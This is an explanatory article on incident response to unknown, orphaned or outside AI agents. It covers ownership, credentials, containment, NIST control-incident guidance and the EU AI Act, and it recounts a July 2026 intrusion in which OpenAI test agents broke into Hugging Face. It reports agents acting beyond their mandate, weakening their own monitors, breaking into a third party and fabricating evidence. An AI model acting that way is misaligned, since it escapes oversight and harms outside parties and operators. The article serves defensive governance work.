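# Incident response when an unknown AI agent misbehaves: ownership, scope of impact and containment

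## AI agents, incidents and what makes an agent unknown

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop, with tools and credentials that let it act on other systems. Incident response is the work of finding out what has gone wrong in an organisation's computer systems, stopping further harm, repairing the damage and telling the people who need to know. When an agent causes the harm, responders have to learn whose agent it is, what it has accessed or changed and how to stop it. All of this is harder when nobody recorded the agent beforehand or when it belongs to another organisation.

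The operator is the person or organisation that deploys and runs the agent. The owner is the named person or team with the authority to stop or change the agent and the duty to answer for it. In a company, the operator is usually the company itself, but the owner should be a specific person or team. The model vendor is the company that hosts the model the agent calls and keeps logs of those calls by account.

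### An export at 02:00

In a hypothetical case, a company keeps its customer records in a database. Four automations log in to it through the same service account, which is a login that software uses in place of a person. Three are ordinary scripts that send invoices, refresh a sales dashboard and remove duplicate entries, and each has an owner on file. The fourth is an AI agent that the company has no record of. An analyst built it to prepare weekly summaries of customer accounts, then left the company months ago without switching it off.

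Suppose that at 02:00 an AI agent starts using a service account to copy customer records to a file-storage service outside the company. The responder on duty can't tell that an agent is doing this, and doesn't know the company has such an agent. She has only an alert showing the account's name, the time, the destination and a rising count of records.

The agent runs on a cloud server that the company rents. It calls a model that an outside vendor hosts, through an account that the analyst's old department still pays for. The responder does not know why the agent started exporting, which is normal in the first hours of a real incident.

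### The parts of an agent and who controls them

On 16 October 2026, three US agencies published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, joint guidance on agents that leave their intended bounds. The agencies were the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards; the National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the intelligence services; and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). "Super intelligence" is the US government's new term for AI. According to the guidance, an agent typically consists of at least one generative model and "scaffolding software" that equips the model with tools. A responder also needs to list the credentials that other systems accept from the agent and the account that pays for the model calls, because these are often the quickest parts to find and cut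 off.

| Part | What it does | Who can see it at work | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Chooses the next step | The model vendor, in its logs of calls; the operator, if the program saves them | The model vendor, by refusing the calls |
| Program | Runs the loop and carries out the steps | Whoever administers the machine it runs on | The operator, or the cloud company that rents out the machine |
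| Tools | Read a database, send a message, change a file | The operator sees the request; the system on the other end logs the effect | The operator, or whoever runs the system on the other end |
| Credentials | Open the other systems | Whoever administers the login system and the systems that accept them | Whoever issued them |
| Paying account | Covers the model calls | The model vendor and whoever receives the bill | The account holder or the model vendor |

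No single party controls every row. The company in the example can revoke the service account within minutes, and it can stop the program once somebody finds the right server. The model vendor could refuse the agent's calls, but it has no reason to suspect anything, and the responder does not yet know which account to ask it about. If an operator runs a freely downloadable model on its own machines, there is no model vendor to block the agent's calls or provide a separate set of logs.

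The vendor and the company also see different records. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by the chief operating officer of the security company Mitiga, describes the split for agents that a vendor hosts. The vendor holds the agent's trajectory, the step-by-step record of what it did. The company holds the audit logs of the databases, cloud services and login systems on which the agent acted. He argues that responders should trust those audit logs over anything the agent reports about itself, because the receiving system writes them and agents have in the past weakened their own monitors. That seems right, but in the 02:00 case the database's log, though accurate, contains only the name of an account that four programs share.

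Switching off one part can also leave the rest working. Ending the program achieves little if its access tokens stay valid and another process can use them, as the TechRadar piece notes. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in a May 2026 NIST workshop raised a similar worry. Isolating a single machine may not stop an agent, they said, because it has access to several tools and connected services.

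Credentials need care because one agent can hold several kinds. Saul (2026), who manages the customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, told the same workshop to catalogue them before an incident. His list covers execution roles (permissions that a cloud service grants to a running program), API keys (strings that a program presents in place of a password), service accounts, chains of trust between services, and tokens that let a program act on someone else's behalf. The analyst's agent has at least two of these, the service account for the database and a key for the model. If responders cut off only the key, the agent would stop reasoning but the database login would stay open. Cutting off the service account would stop the export, but it would also stop the invoices.

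### The stages of a response

NIST has published a guide to incident response since 2004. The current edition is SP 800-61r3, of April 2025. In it Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025), in *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, gave up the older picture of a response as a self-contained loop that a specialist team ran from preparation to review. That picture suited a time when incidents were rare and a team usually finished in a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months. The guide instead uses six functions:

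- Govern: the organisation sets, communicates and monitors its policy and strategy for cybersecurity risk.
- Identify: it works out what its current cybersecurity risks are.
- Protect: it puts safeguards in place against those risks.
- Detect: it finds and analyses possible attacks and compromises.
- Respond: it acts on an incident that it has detected.
- Recover: it restores the assets and operations that the incident affected.

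Detect, Respond and Recover make up incident response, and Govern, Identify and Protect are broader, ongoing work that supports it. Containment, or stopping further harm before anyone has found or fixed the cause, belongs mainly to Respond.

An unknown agent is a gap in the Govern and Identify functions that nobody notices until Detect. Nelson and colleagues recommend that an organisation's policy settle in advance which roles may disconnect or shut down technology, and that asset owners advise on what to save first. Both recommendations assume that the organisation has a list of its technology. The responder at 02:00 has a list, but the agent is not on it, so she uses it to contact the owners of three scripts. She may spend the first hour ruling out those scripts or, worse, wrongly conclude that one of them was responsible.

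### When the AI system is the source

SP 800-61r3 takes its definition of a cybersecurity incident from US federal law. An incident is an occurrence that, without lawful authority, actually or imminently jeopardises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or an information system. The definition also includes occurrences that violate, or imminently threaten to violate, the law or the rules on security and acceptable use. All seven of the guide's examples involve an attacker, including ransomware, phishing and a break-in at a software supplier.

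*800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026), presented at the May workshop, lists the roles AI might play in an incident: victim or target, deceiver (a better phishing writer, or a decoy that a defender sets up), or force-multiplier for attacker or defender. Each role assumes that somebody is attacking, so the list is a poor fit for an agent that does damage with no attacker involved. The opening talk, *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), instead distinguishes incidents with AI as the object, where an attacker compromises the system, from incidents with AI as the subject, where its use or failure causes the harm.

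The October guidance picks out one portion of the second group and names it a control incident. It has these elements:

- one or more agents take significant actions;
- the actions are "uninstructed", meaning that neither the operator nor any adversarial source directed the agent to take them;
- the actions compromise policies, controls or security measures, explicit or implicit;
- the operator had imposed those measures to define the scope of the task or to ensure human oversight.

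An event can count as a control incident even if it harms nobody outside the organisation or happens while a developer is still training the agent. A near-miss is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one.

NIST, NSA and CISA identify a control incident by its source, the AI system, whereas the older definition of a cybersecurity incident concerns the target, a system or its information. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into a third party's computers without being directed to. A control incident can also have nothing to do with computer security in the usual sense, as when an agent moves physical machinery, contacts outsiders or executes a financial transaction without authority.

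The 02:00 export looks like both, since an agent is the source and customer data is the target. The older definition would probably have been enough to start a response, because its second half covers breaches of security policy and acceptable use without mentioning an attacker. The new term prompts responders to look at the agent as well as the database, and gives a name to cases in which no information system is harmed. The guidance is voluntary, but lawyers writing in the National Law Review expect the new definition to shape contracts, insurance questionnaires and litigation.

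President Trump signed an executive order on 29 September 2026 that directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" and "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" and "AI". Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* prints the full text, which gives the new term the same coverage as the existing statutory definition of AI. The term "SI control incident" therefore does not imply superhuman intelligence. Agencies do not have to change older documents, so federal guidance from 2025 and late 2026 uses different words for the same technology. The order also calls for proposed legislation within 60 days to establish a federal definition, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, so the two terms could later differ in meaning.

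More importantly, a footnote in the guidance treats an agent's actions as instructed if the agent is obeying text that an attacker planted for it to read, which security people call prompt injection. The same applies to the actions of a model into which somebody has deliberately built a backdoor. Neither kind of action counts as the primary cause of a control incident. The National Law Review article reduces the test to whether the agent itself departed from its mandate.

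The exclusion is there for a decent reason. A developer whose agent misbehaves unprompted needs a different fix from one whose agent followed an outsider's instructions, and combining the two cases would make it harder to count either. But the test depends on the cause, which responders usually learn late. The database log at 02:00 would be identical whether or not somebody's email had told the analyst's agent to export the records. Containment comes before the cause is known, so a company would be wrong to wait to classify the event before acting. The TechRadar piece counts the exclusion among the document's blind spots for companies that may end up as victims, and that criticism holds when the question is when to respond.

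The definition is also hard to apply when an agent causes harm while staying within its permissions. Craig Porter, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told a 2026 security conference that "there may be no attacker here" and that the system may be behaving as authorised. He predicted, in TechTarget's *It's time to update incident response for the AI era*, that at least 80% of unauthorised AI transactions will come from internal breaches of company policy, including misguided AI behaviour, and fewer from malicious attacks. The article gives no data to support the forecast, but the problem he describes is real, and it is worst for an agent without a record. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend instructions that clearly identify the scope of an agent's task. Any instructions the departed analyst wrote were not recorded, and the service account's permissions allow bulk reads because the dashboard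 script needs them. Whether the agent exceeded its scope therefore depends on the word "implicit" in the definition and on someone's reconstruction of what the analyst intended.

The guidance is for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents with limited supervision, though it says its practices may also apply to those who deploy them. NIST plans to revise SP 800-61, and MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes a Part A on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and a possible Part B on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), the notice that accompanied its workshop findings in November, also lists the division of responsibilities among model developers, deployers and users as work still to do. For now, a company like the one in the example has to combine a guide that assumes an attacker with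 guidance written mainly for AI developers.

### Four ways of being unknown

An AI agent may be "unknown" because a record of it is missing, because nobody responsible for it can be found, because the logs don't distinguish it from other programs, or because another organisation holds the information needed to identify it. The first step in the response depends on which of these applies.

An unregistered agent is missing from the records of the organisation in which it runs. This can be the mildest case, because the person who built the agent may work nearby and be able to stop it, and the company owns the machine and the credentials and pays the bill. But the responder doesn't know there is an agent to ask about.

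An orphaned agent is one that still runs after its owner has left or its purpose has ended. It may be fully documented, but the listed contact may be a closed mailbox or a manager who remembers the project but doesn't know how to turn the agent off. Similar problems occur without AI. In MeriTalk's *USDA Official*, Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, said he struggled to find the right contacts during a recent database intrusion because some of the people he used to work with had left or lost their posts to workforce reductions. With an orphaned agent, the person who left may also have been the only one who knew what the software was for.

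Other agents are unknown because they act through a shared account. The company may have a full record of such an agent and a helpful owner on hand, yet still be unable to tell whether the agent took a logged action. It lacks attribution, the link from an observed action to the agent, account and operator behind it. The TechRadar piece recommends a separate, short-lived and revocable credential for every agent, and ExecutiveGov reports that participants in NIST's workshop discussed stronger governance of the service accounts that agents use. A list of agents would not help much here, because a responder who read all four names on it still would not know which agent to stop.

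An agent can also be unknown to the victim because another organisation runs it. The operator may know everything about the agent, but the victim sees only traffic arriving from outside. By the TechRadar author's count, four AI developers disclosed roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised agent actions during training or evaluation between July and October 2026, and in about half of the incidents an agent reached an outside party. He runs a business in this field and compiled the tally himself, so the proportion is rough. Those outside parties had no record of the agent to consult and no owner to call, and they could cut it off only from their own side. A readiness checklist from the security training organisation SANS includes checking whether a company's response plan covers a vendor's internal test that breaches its systems, including whom to call, what to request and what the company owes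 its customers.

An agent can be unknown in several of these ways at once. Three of the four apply to the example agent inside the company, because it has no record, its builder has left and it shares an account. The fourth applies at the firm that runs the file-storage service, where the agent belongs to another organisation, though the firm may see only a customer uploading files. Fixing one gap leaves the others open. If the analyst had registered her agent when she built it, the record would have named someone who no longer worked there after she resigned, and the log would still show one account for four programs.

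An agent can move from one category to another over time. A registered agent becomes an orphan when its owner resigns, even though its software hasn't changed. It becomes an agent behind a shared account when a colleague reuses its login for a new script.

### Purchased software and sub-agents

Suppose the company buys a customer-service package, and an update adds an agent that reads complaints and edits customer records. The package is on the company's list of software, but the agent isn't on any list. It is unclear who the operator is, because the definition of an operator requires one party to both deploy and run the agent. The company deployed it, in the sense that somebody accepted the update and granted the agent access, but the supplier runs the program, chooses the model and pays for the calls.

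The company can revoke the access it granted and read its own audit logs. The supplier has the trajectory and can stop the program. The model vendor knows the supplier as its customer and may never have heard of the company, so the company has to request logs through the supplier. For the company, this agent is therefore unregistered and run by another organisation. An entry reading "customer-service package" does not register the agent, because it omits both the agent and what the agent may do.

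The contract with the supplier should address the second problem. Nelson and colleagues advise that contracts with service providers define who does what in an incident, including whether the provider may immediately deactivate a service to contain it. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response* (2026) likewise puts provider and consumer responsibilities under their own heading. Without such terms, the company can still cut off the agent's access to company records, but it cannot make the supplier stop the agent and has no assured way to learn what else the agent did.

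Many agents start sub-agents to handle parts of a task. Under the definition that NIST, NSA and CISA use, a single agent system may contain several sub-agents and the software that coordinates them. On that reading, a sub-agent shares its parent's registration. This works as long as the sub-agent runs inside the parent's program, uses only the parent's credentials and stops when the parent stops. Even then, the two may look the same in a log because they share an account, so investigators may be unable to tell which one acted even though both are registered.

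The parent agent's record no longer covers a sub-agent once the sub-agent outlives its parent or obtains a credential that the record does not list. The sub-agent is then unregistered, and also orphaned if the parent has finished its task. This can happen within minutes, without a human building anything. The October guidance asks organisations to identify, map and restrict the ways an agent's activity might persist, and to use single-use infrastructure where possible, both of which would make this less likely. A responder who finds a sub-agent at work can check whether stopping the registered parent also stops the sub-agent and closes every login it holds. If so, one record is enough for both; otherwise, the sub-agent needs its own record and owner.

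## Ownership: who can stop an agent and who answers for it

The owner named in a record often can't do what an incident responder needs, because "owner" covers several roles: who built the agent, who approved it, whose credentials it uses, who depends on its output, who can switch it off and who is liable for the damage. One person may fill most of these roles in a small team, but in the 02:00 export they are split among a former employee and at least four teams.

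| Role | What the responder needs from it | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Builder | How the agent works and where it runs | The analyst, who has left |
| Approver | The purpose and limits the company agreed to | Nobody; a manager knew of the agent but never signed it off |
| Credential holder | Which logins to close, and what else uses them | The database team, which administers the service account |
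| Dependants | What will stop if the agent or its login stops | Sales staff, who read the summaries; the finance team, whose invoice script shares the login |
| People who can switch it off | Somebody to carry out the order | The cloud team for the server, the database team for the login |
| Liable party | Compensation and legal notices | Probably the company |

The records and powers a responder needs are commonly split between teams. An opinion article in Infosecurity Magazine notes that they may be held by an identity team, a risk owner, a platform team and security operations. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Agent Security Starts with Scope Control* (2026), which reports on a survey of organisations, says that many agents run on shared credentials or on access borrowed from whoever created them. Over time it becomes unclear who approves changes to the agent and who should respond when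 it goes wrong. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) claims that most organisations cannot say who is responsible when their AI systems cause harm. The claim appears in the introduction without a figure, so it is better evidence of what worries practitioners than of how common the problem is.

Responses can be much faster when the people who can stop an agent are also the ones who answer for it. An agent left its intended bounds during an evaluation at the UK's AI Security Institute, and the institute's team contained the incident within an hour. Infosecurity Magazine credits the monitoring, but it presumably also helped that the people who noticed the problem were running the test.

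### Authority, ability and liability

The responder at 02:00 can have the service account disabled within minutes, but she doesn't have permission to stop the company's invoices. FedScoop's *Can government and industry prove they’re ready for a cyberattack?*, by an executive at a security-testing company, describes a similar gap in an imagined exercise. A team detects somebody using stolen credentials, but the analyst doesn't know who can approve disabling the account. The "mission owner", who is responsible for the service that the account supports, wants to know more about the effect on operations before deciding, and the intruder still has access in the meantime.

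*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) lists the powers that human reviewers of AI agents need: to stop an agent, pause a workflow, revoke access to tools, undo staged actions or force a return to manual work. Reid and colleagues warn that without such powers, people can approve what an agent does but cannot meaningfully intervene. The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, prepared the report for the Australian government.

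Liability concerns who pays or faces legal consequences afterwards. It will often fall on an organisation, whereas shutting down an agent requires a person who can be reached. The liable party may be unable to stop the agent, for instance when a supplier runs it, and a model vendor that could refuse the agent's calls may have no liability. Company policies should separate liability from the authority to stop an agent, because an engineer who expects to answer for any damage if she intervenes will hesitate to do so.

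Who has authority to stop an agent could also affect the company's liability. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* predicts that the October guidance, although voluntary, will become a benchmark for whether a company designed and deployed its AI reasonably. Recommended practices include building mechanisms that rapidly block, contain or terminate an agent's activity. If courts adopt that benchmark, a claimant could point out that nobody at the company had authority to use such a mechanism at night.

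The guidance also recommends that training runs, evaluations and deployments start or resume only when leadership is satisfied with the risk, and that the organisation document the risk it has accepted. Restarting an agent should therefore require more senior approval than stopping it. A company can let a duty responder stop most agents alone, because a mistaken stop usually just delays a report, while a mistaken restart can repeat the incident. But if an agent or a shared login supports an essential service, the mission owner has to be part of the decision and must be reachable at night.

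### The questions in the order a responder needs them

1. Who may authorise a shutdown now? If the policy gives the duty responder that power, she can act at once. Otherwise she needs somebody on call who has it, and this need not be the agent's owner.
2. Who can carry it out? The person who gives the order seldom has administrator access to the server, the login system and the model account, so the responder may need a different colleague for each.
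3. Who depends on the agent, or on anything it shares with other programs? Amazon's Saul tells companies to work out beforehand what they can isolate without breaking production, and what it would cost to do nothing. The person authorising the shutdown needs both answers, though fast-moving harm may force a decision without them.
4. Whose credentials does the agent use? The answer shows which logins will stay open after the program stops, and whom to ask to close them.
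5. Who built it, or who understands it now? That person may know about a second copy or a scheduled restart.
6. Who approved it, and for what purpose? The Cloud Security Alliance describes investigators asking whether an agent is misbehaving or doing exactly what somebody configured it to do. They can't tell without knowing what the company agreed to.
7. Who will accept the risk of switching it on again?
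8. Who is liable?

Assigning blame comes last, partly because it depends on knowing the cause. In-Q-Tel (2026), a non-profit investor that works with US intelligence agencies, says it can take weeks to understand why an AI system failed. It therefore recommends writing a short-term containment plan before deployment that covers what to do with the system in the meantime. People are also likely to be slower to claim an agent as theirs if the first call they get sounds like an accusation.

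Companies should collect evidence early, even if they leave the question of liability until last. The National Law Review advises companies to run investigations under a lawyer's direction where appropriate, so that legal privilege protects the findings. A lawyer may therefore join on the first day, but shouldn't delay shutting down the agent.

Infosecurity Magazine suggests a simple rehearsal in which a company picks one agent in production and one consequential action that agent took last week, then tries to explain the action from existing records alone. The company could also ask the first two questions above and check whether it can reach anyone to answer them.

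### Four hard cases

When an employee leaves, a company normally disables her personal login, and an agent that borrowed her access may well stop at the same moment. An agent on a service account keeps running, as the analyst's did after she left. Her former manager, the staff who read the summaries, or the department that pays for the model calls could become its new owner. The department head has the best claim, because she can stop the agent by closing the model account and has a reason to look at the bill. The staff who read the summaries have the strongest interest in keeping the agent running, so they are a poor choice as the only people who can stop it.

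An employee can also bring in an agent without building anything. When she clicks "Allow" on a consent screen, the login system issues a token that lets an outside company's agent read her mail or files. This is an OAuth grant, a standard way to give one program limited access to an account on another. Reid and colleagues note that suppliers now embed agents in everyday office tools, which puts them in front of non-technical staff by default.

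The employee approved the access, but that hardly makes her the owner. She can't change how the agent works, and she probably had no authority to expose the customer files that her account can open. A better candidate is whoever decides which outside applications staff may connect, since that person can have the grant revoked while she is asleep. A company that follows the October guidance closely could still miss the connection. TechRadar points out that the guidance's monitoring layers cover the model, its surrounding software, the host machine and the network, but not OAuth grants.

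When an agent acts under a manager's login, every log entry carries the manager's name. If he truthfully tells the responder that he was in bed at the time, she may wrongly conclude that somebody stole his password. Resetting it and ending his sessions may stop the agent, but it also locks out a person whose approval she may need. The agent can also approve anything the manager can, including payments that the company entrusted to his judgement. These problems support Reid and colleagues' advice against running agents on the credentials of the person they serve. The manager is a natural owner for such an agent, provided he knows it exists.

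When a supplier hosts an agent, naming one owner is not enough, because the customer controls the agent's access and the supplier controls the program. It may also be hard to tell who built the agent, since some suppliers send their own engineers to tailor it inside the customer's organisation. ExecutiveGov reports that participants in NIST's May workshop said procurement channels could make it harder to get information during an incident, because resellers, cloud companies and other vendors may control the records and the means of repair. They wanted contracts to include audit rights, incident notification and commitments on evidence. A company that bought its agent through a reseller may have no direct claim on the firm that can switch the agent off. Where there is no contract at all, finding the operator requires a separate investigation.

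### One named owner, or agreed roles

Infosecurity Magazine and the Cloud Security Alliance both recommend a specific owner for each agent. Reid and colleagues propose linking every agent's identifier to a named person who oversees its configuration and behaviour. The threat of dismissal or a lawsuit does not deter an agent, so a human has to answer for it, much as a manager answers for a team. If several people share that duty, each can assume that another is dealing with the problem. A named owner also has a reason to ask what the agent may do before it starts, and to retire it when nobody needs it.

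Ownership is harder to maintain at scale. Kurtz and Krawiecka cite estimates that machine identities, the logins and keys that software uses, outnumber human ones by more than 80 to 1. Most don't belong to AI agents, but if agents multiply in the same way, an employee could end up as the owner of dozens of agents she never looks at.

Chains of agents raise a more serious objection. Suppose three agents handle refunds. The first reads complaints and estimates each customer's loss, the second adds a goodwill payment, and the third pays any total below a set limit. The estimates are slightly too high, the goodwill payments add to them, and every total stays under the limit. The company overpays thousands of customers, but no agent has broken a rule, and each owner can truthfully say that their agent did its job.

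Reid and colleagues call this diffuse causation, meaning that the harm emerges from many individually reasonable actions and no single step is decisive. They separate it from cases in which the log is incomplete, or complete but hard to interpret. Better record-keeping helps in those cases, but the refund case has no culprit for it to identify.

In mid-2025, four agents in the AI Village, a public experiment run by a project of the non-profit Sage, spent four days searching for a list of 93 contacts that OpenAI's o3 had made up. Claude Sonnet then created an empty file with the list's name, and the agents treated the file as proof that the list existed until a human stepped in. Reid and colleagues use the episode to show how a false belief spreads among agents. It isn't a pure case of diffuse causation, because it began with an identifiable error, but an inquiry that stopped at o3 would have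 missed the file that kept the agents believing the list was real. One organisation ran the whole experiment, so it could step in without first working out which agent was at fault.

The reply to the objection works in the same way. Reid and colleagues propose that accountability can attach to roles the organisation allocates in advance, such as system owners, approval authorities and control owners (who are responsible for particular safeguards). In the refund case, the head of customer service might answer for the whole chain and a finance manager for the payment limit. After the overpayment, the company would go to those two people without having to prove which agent went wrong.

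This reply mostly succeeds within one organisation, but it asks somebody to answer for an outcome she neither chose nor foresaw. That is fair only if she also has the power to stop the chain. Responders still need names, since a role that nobody fills at 02:00 is no use to them. A chain needs a named owner for the whole and for each safeguard, rather than just an owner for each agent.

Most companies may not need the more elaborate version yet. The firms that Reid and colleagues consulted in 2026 rarely connected agents on purpose, apart from using coding tools that start helper agents. But the researchers spoke to only a selection of firms, and the market is changing quickly.

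The reply is weaker when a chain crosses organisations, because no one person can stop all of it. The organisations then need an agreement, made in advance, that covers obligations, disputes and liability. Such agreements seem to be rare. The Future Society (2026) lists accountability that is "fragmented across the value chain" among the main points from a 2025 meeting on serious AI incidents. MeriTalk reports that participants in NIST's workshop also stressed the need for clear responsibilities across vendors and partners.

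### Provider and deployer in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act divides many of its duties between providers and deployers. According to a summary of Article 3 by Agent Liability EU, a compliance website, a provider builds an AI system and supplies it to others or brings it into use under its own name. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority in a commercial context. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) calls them simply developers and users. An agent's operator will usually be its deployer. The model vendor isn't automatically the agent's provider, because somebody else may have built the agent around the model.

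The company in the example might be both provider and deployer under the wording of the definition, because its analyst developed an agent and put it to use there. The compliance website says a company that builds an outside model into its own processes is almost always a deployer, which seems too hasty a conclusion here. The website adds that under Article 25 a deployer can take on a provider's full obligations in four circumstances, including when it places a high-risk system on the market under its own name.

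The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, changed several of the dates.

| Duty | Whom it binds | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Support staff in learning to use AI competently | Provider and deployer | Already applies |
| Tell people that they are dealing with an AI system | Provider | Since 2 August 2026 |
| Disclose deepfakes | Deployer | Since 2 August 2026 |
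| Mark generated content in machine-readable form | Provider | Since 2 August 2026 for new systems; from 2 December 2026 for older ones |
| Obey new bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material | Both, the deployer more narrowly | From 2 December 2026 |
| Meet the high-risk rules for standalone systems | Provider and deployer | From 2 December 2027 |
| Meet the high-risk rules for AI built into regulated products | Provider and deployer | From 2 August 2028 |

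As of November 2026, the staff training duty and most of the transparency duties apply, but the high-risk duties do not. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) and the Slovenian regulator AKOS give the transparency dates, and Data Protection Report (2026) covers staff training and the high-risk rules. Guides from earlier in the year, including Kurtz and Krawiecka's paper, say most high-risk requirements apply from 2 August 2026, which is now wrong. National market surveillance authorities did receive their enforcement powers on 2 August, but according to Data Protection Report, enforcement in practice depends on each country having set up its authority.

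The new bans show how the Act splits responsibility between providers and deployers. According to the law firm Cooley, the standard for providers includes reasonable safeguards against foreseeable misuse, while a deployer breaks the ban only by using the system for the forbidden purpose. This division suits a tool whose user decides on each use better than an agent that does something neither party chose.

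None of this would help the responder much at 02:00. An agent that writes internal summaries doesn't talk to the public and probably falls outside the high-risk class, so the only duty left is to train staff. Where the Act does bind the deployer, it binds the company, which must still decide which employee can order a shutdown.

### Six hours from an account to a person

At 02:00 the responder looks up the service account. The login system lists the database team as its administrator and gives a contact for each of the three scripts, but none for the account as a whole. She calls all three. The owner of the invoice script answers at once and asks her to leave the account alone until the morning's invoices have gone out. The other two have called back by 03:10. None of the scripts sends files outside the company.

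She then asks the network engineer on call which machine is sending data to the file-storage service. He traces the traffic to a rented cloud server. By 05:00 the cloud team has found the server's record, which shows the analyst's login, disabled months ago, and a billing code for her old department.

The staff directory still names the analyst's manager, who has since moved to another part of the company. He reads the message at 06:45. He remembers the summaries but says that he never formally approved the agent and no longer has authority over that department. He passes on the name of its current head, who has never heard of the agent. At 08:00, after checking that nobody needs the summaries that day, she authorises the cloud team to stop the server.

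The responder has spent 70 minutes on the wrong programs, 110 minutes tracing the network traffic to a department, and three hours getting from the department to a person with authority. Perfect technical tracing would not have shortened the last three hours, which are half of the delay. The six-hour total is plausible. In the Cloud Security Alliance's survey, 58% of organisations said that detecting and responding to an agent incident takes five hours or longer, although the figure doesn't separate the search for an owner from the rest of the work.

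If the company's policy had allowed the duty responder to suspend any account that was sending customer records outside the company, she could have stopped the export without first finding the agent's owner, although some invoices would have been late. The department head can stop the server and close the model account that her budget pays for, but the finance team has to decide whether to suspend the service account, because it also runs the invoices.

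## Tracing an agent back to its operator from outside

A victim with no connection to an agent's operator has only the traces the agent left on its systems, while a customer harmed by its supplier's agent at least has a contract and somebody to call.

In the 02:00 export, the firm that runs the file-storage service could be in that position if the uploads slow the service for its other customers and it wants whoever runs the agent to stop them. Its records show a storage account, the network address of a rented server and the time of each upload, but not that an AI agent is at work, which model it uses or who pays for the model calls.

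The storage firm lacks the model vendor's logs, which contain the text that the agent sent to the model, the replies, the times and the paying account. A reply may include a request to upload a file, but the vendor can't see whether the upload went ahead or whom it affected. If the firm complained about an agent that was active at 02:14, the vendor would have no efficient way to find the right session among all those running at that minute. The firm also may not know which vendor to ask.

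Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, call this division the observability gap. They accept that investigators can already close it in a single case by combining platform records, server logs, payment trails and legal process, as they do with human attackers. But they worry that every case needs its own investigation across several organisations, and that agents may cause incidents faster than anyone can investigate them.

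### How Hugging Face and OpenAI found the connection

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their intended bounds and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face could see the intrusion but didn't know whose agents were responsible, and OpenAI didn't know where its agents had been.

- 9 July: The agents took the first of about 17,600 actions that Hugging Face later reconstructed. They used a machine that belonged to neither company as their base, according to the summary of Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) that Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, reprints.
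- 11 to 13 July: The agents were inside Hugging Face's production systems, until its staff stopped them.
- 16 July: Hugging Face made the intrusion public in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It had reported the matter to law enforcement, but it didn't know which model the agents used, or even whether a vendor hosted that model.
- 17 July: OpenAI wrote to Hugging Face as an ordinary customer, to ask whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data.
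- 19 July: A monitoring alert led OpenAI to unusual activity on its own systems. It linked the activity to a test it was running and saw no sign of a connection with Hugging Face.
- 20 July: OpenAI's responders examined an account at a third company where the agents had stored files, and found Hugging Face credentials there. When they reported this, Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. Its investigators had also come across the same storage account and the network name of an OpenAI server.
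- 21 July: OpenAI announced that its models were responsible.

The entries for 17 to 20 July follow OpenAI's August technical report. Other accounts date the first contact differently. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on a conference talk by OpenAI, dates the customer enquiry to 16 July. *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* (Satter, Seetharaman and Cai, Reuters), whose sources include Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf, reports that the two companies first communicated on or around 20 July. These accounts may not conflict, because a routine customer enquiry could easily have gone to people who weren't handling the break-in.

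Hugging Face had plenty of evidence by 16 July, including a log of more than 17,000 events that it had analysed with AI tools in hours instead of the usual days. It had also noticed that the agents seemed to run on a program built for security research. This was close to the truth, but many people could have been using that type of software.

The connection came from three items that both companies had on record: the credentials, the storage account and the server name. The server name alone could have pointed to OpenAI if Hugging Face had found and recognised it earlier. The companies made the connection a week after the intrusion ended and four days after it became public.

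OpenAI started looking when it did partly by luck. The alert on 19 July came from agents interfering with OpenAI's own infrastructure, which OpenAI describes as separate from the events that led to Hugging Face. If the agents had interfered less, OpenAI might have started looking much later. The case was also unusually easy because OpenAI was both the operator and the model vendor, so it could examine the test, the files and the model calls itself. If one of its customers had been running the agents, the customer would have had to find the stored files.

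Most of this account depends on what OpenAI has chosen to publish. Its first statement (OpenAI, 2026) said that its security team had discovered the activity internally but gave no date. A week later, Forlini (2026) pointed out in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that the public still didn't know when OpenAI had realised its models were to blame. The August report gave the date, which was after Hugging Face's disclosure. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, spent six days at OpenAI reviewing how the agents had behaved, but Redwood Research says the review did not cover OpenAI's investigation process. Hugging Face took part in the exchange on 20 July and has worked with OpenAI on the investigation since, which gives some reason to trust the main facts.

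### A protocol for finding the account

Chocron and colleagues propose a protocol for deliberately creating the kind of match that the two companies found by accident. It involves five parties: the victim, the agent, its operator, the model vendor and an "authority". The authority is a body entitled to make tracing requests, such as a police force, a platform's abuse team or an infrastructure provider. It acts for victims so vendors don't have to deal with requests from everybody.

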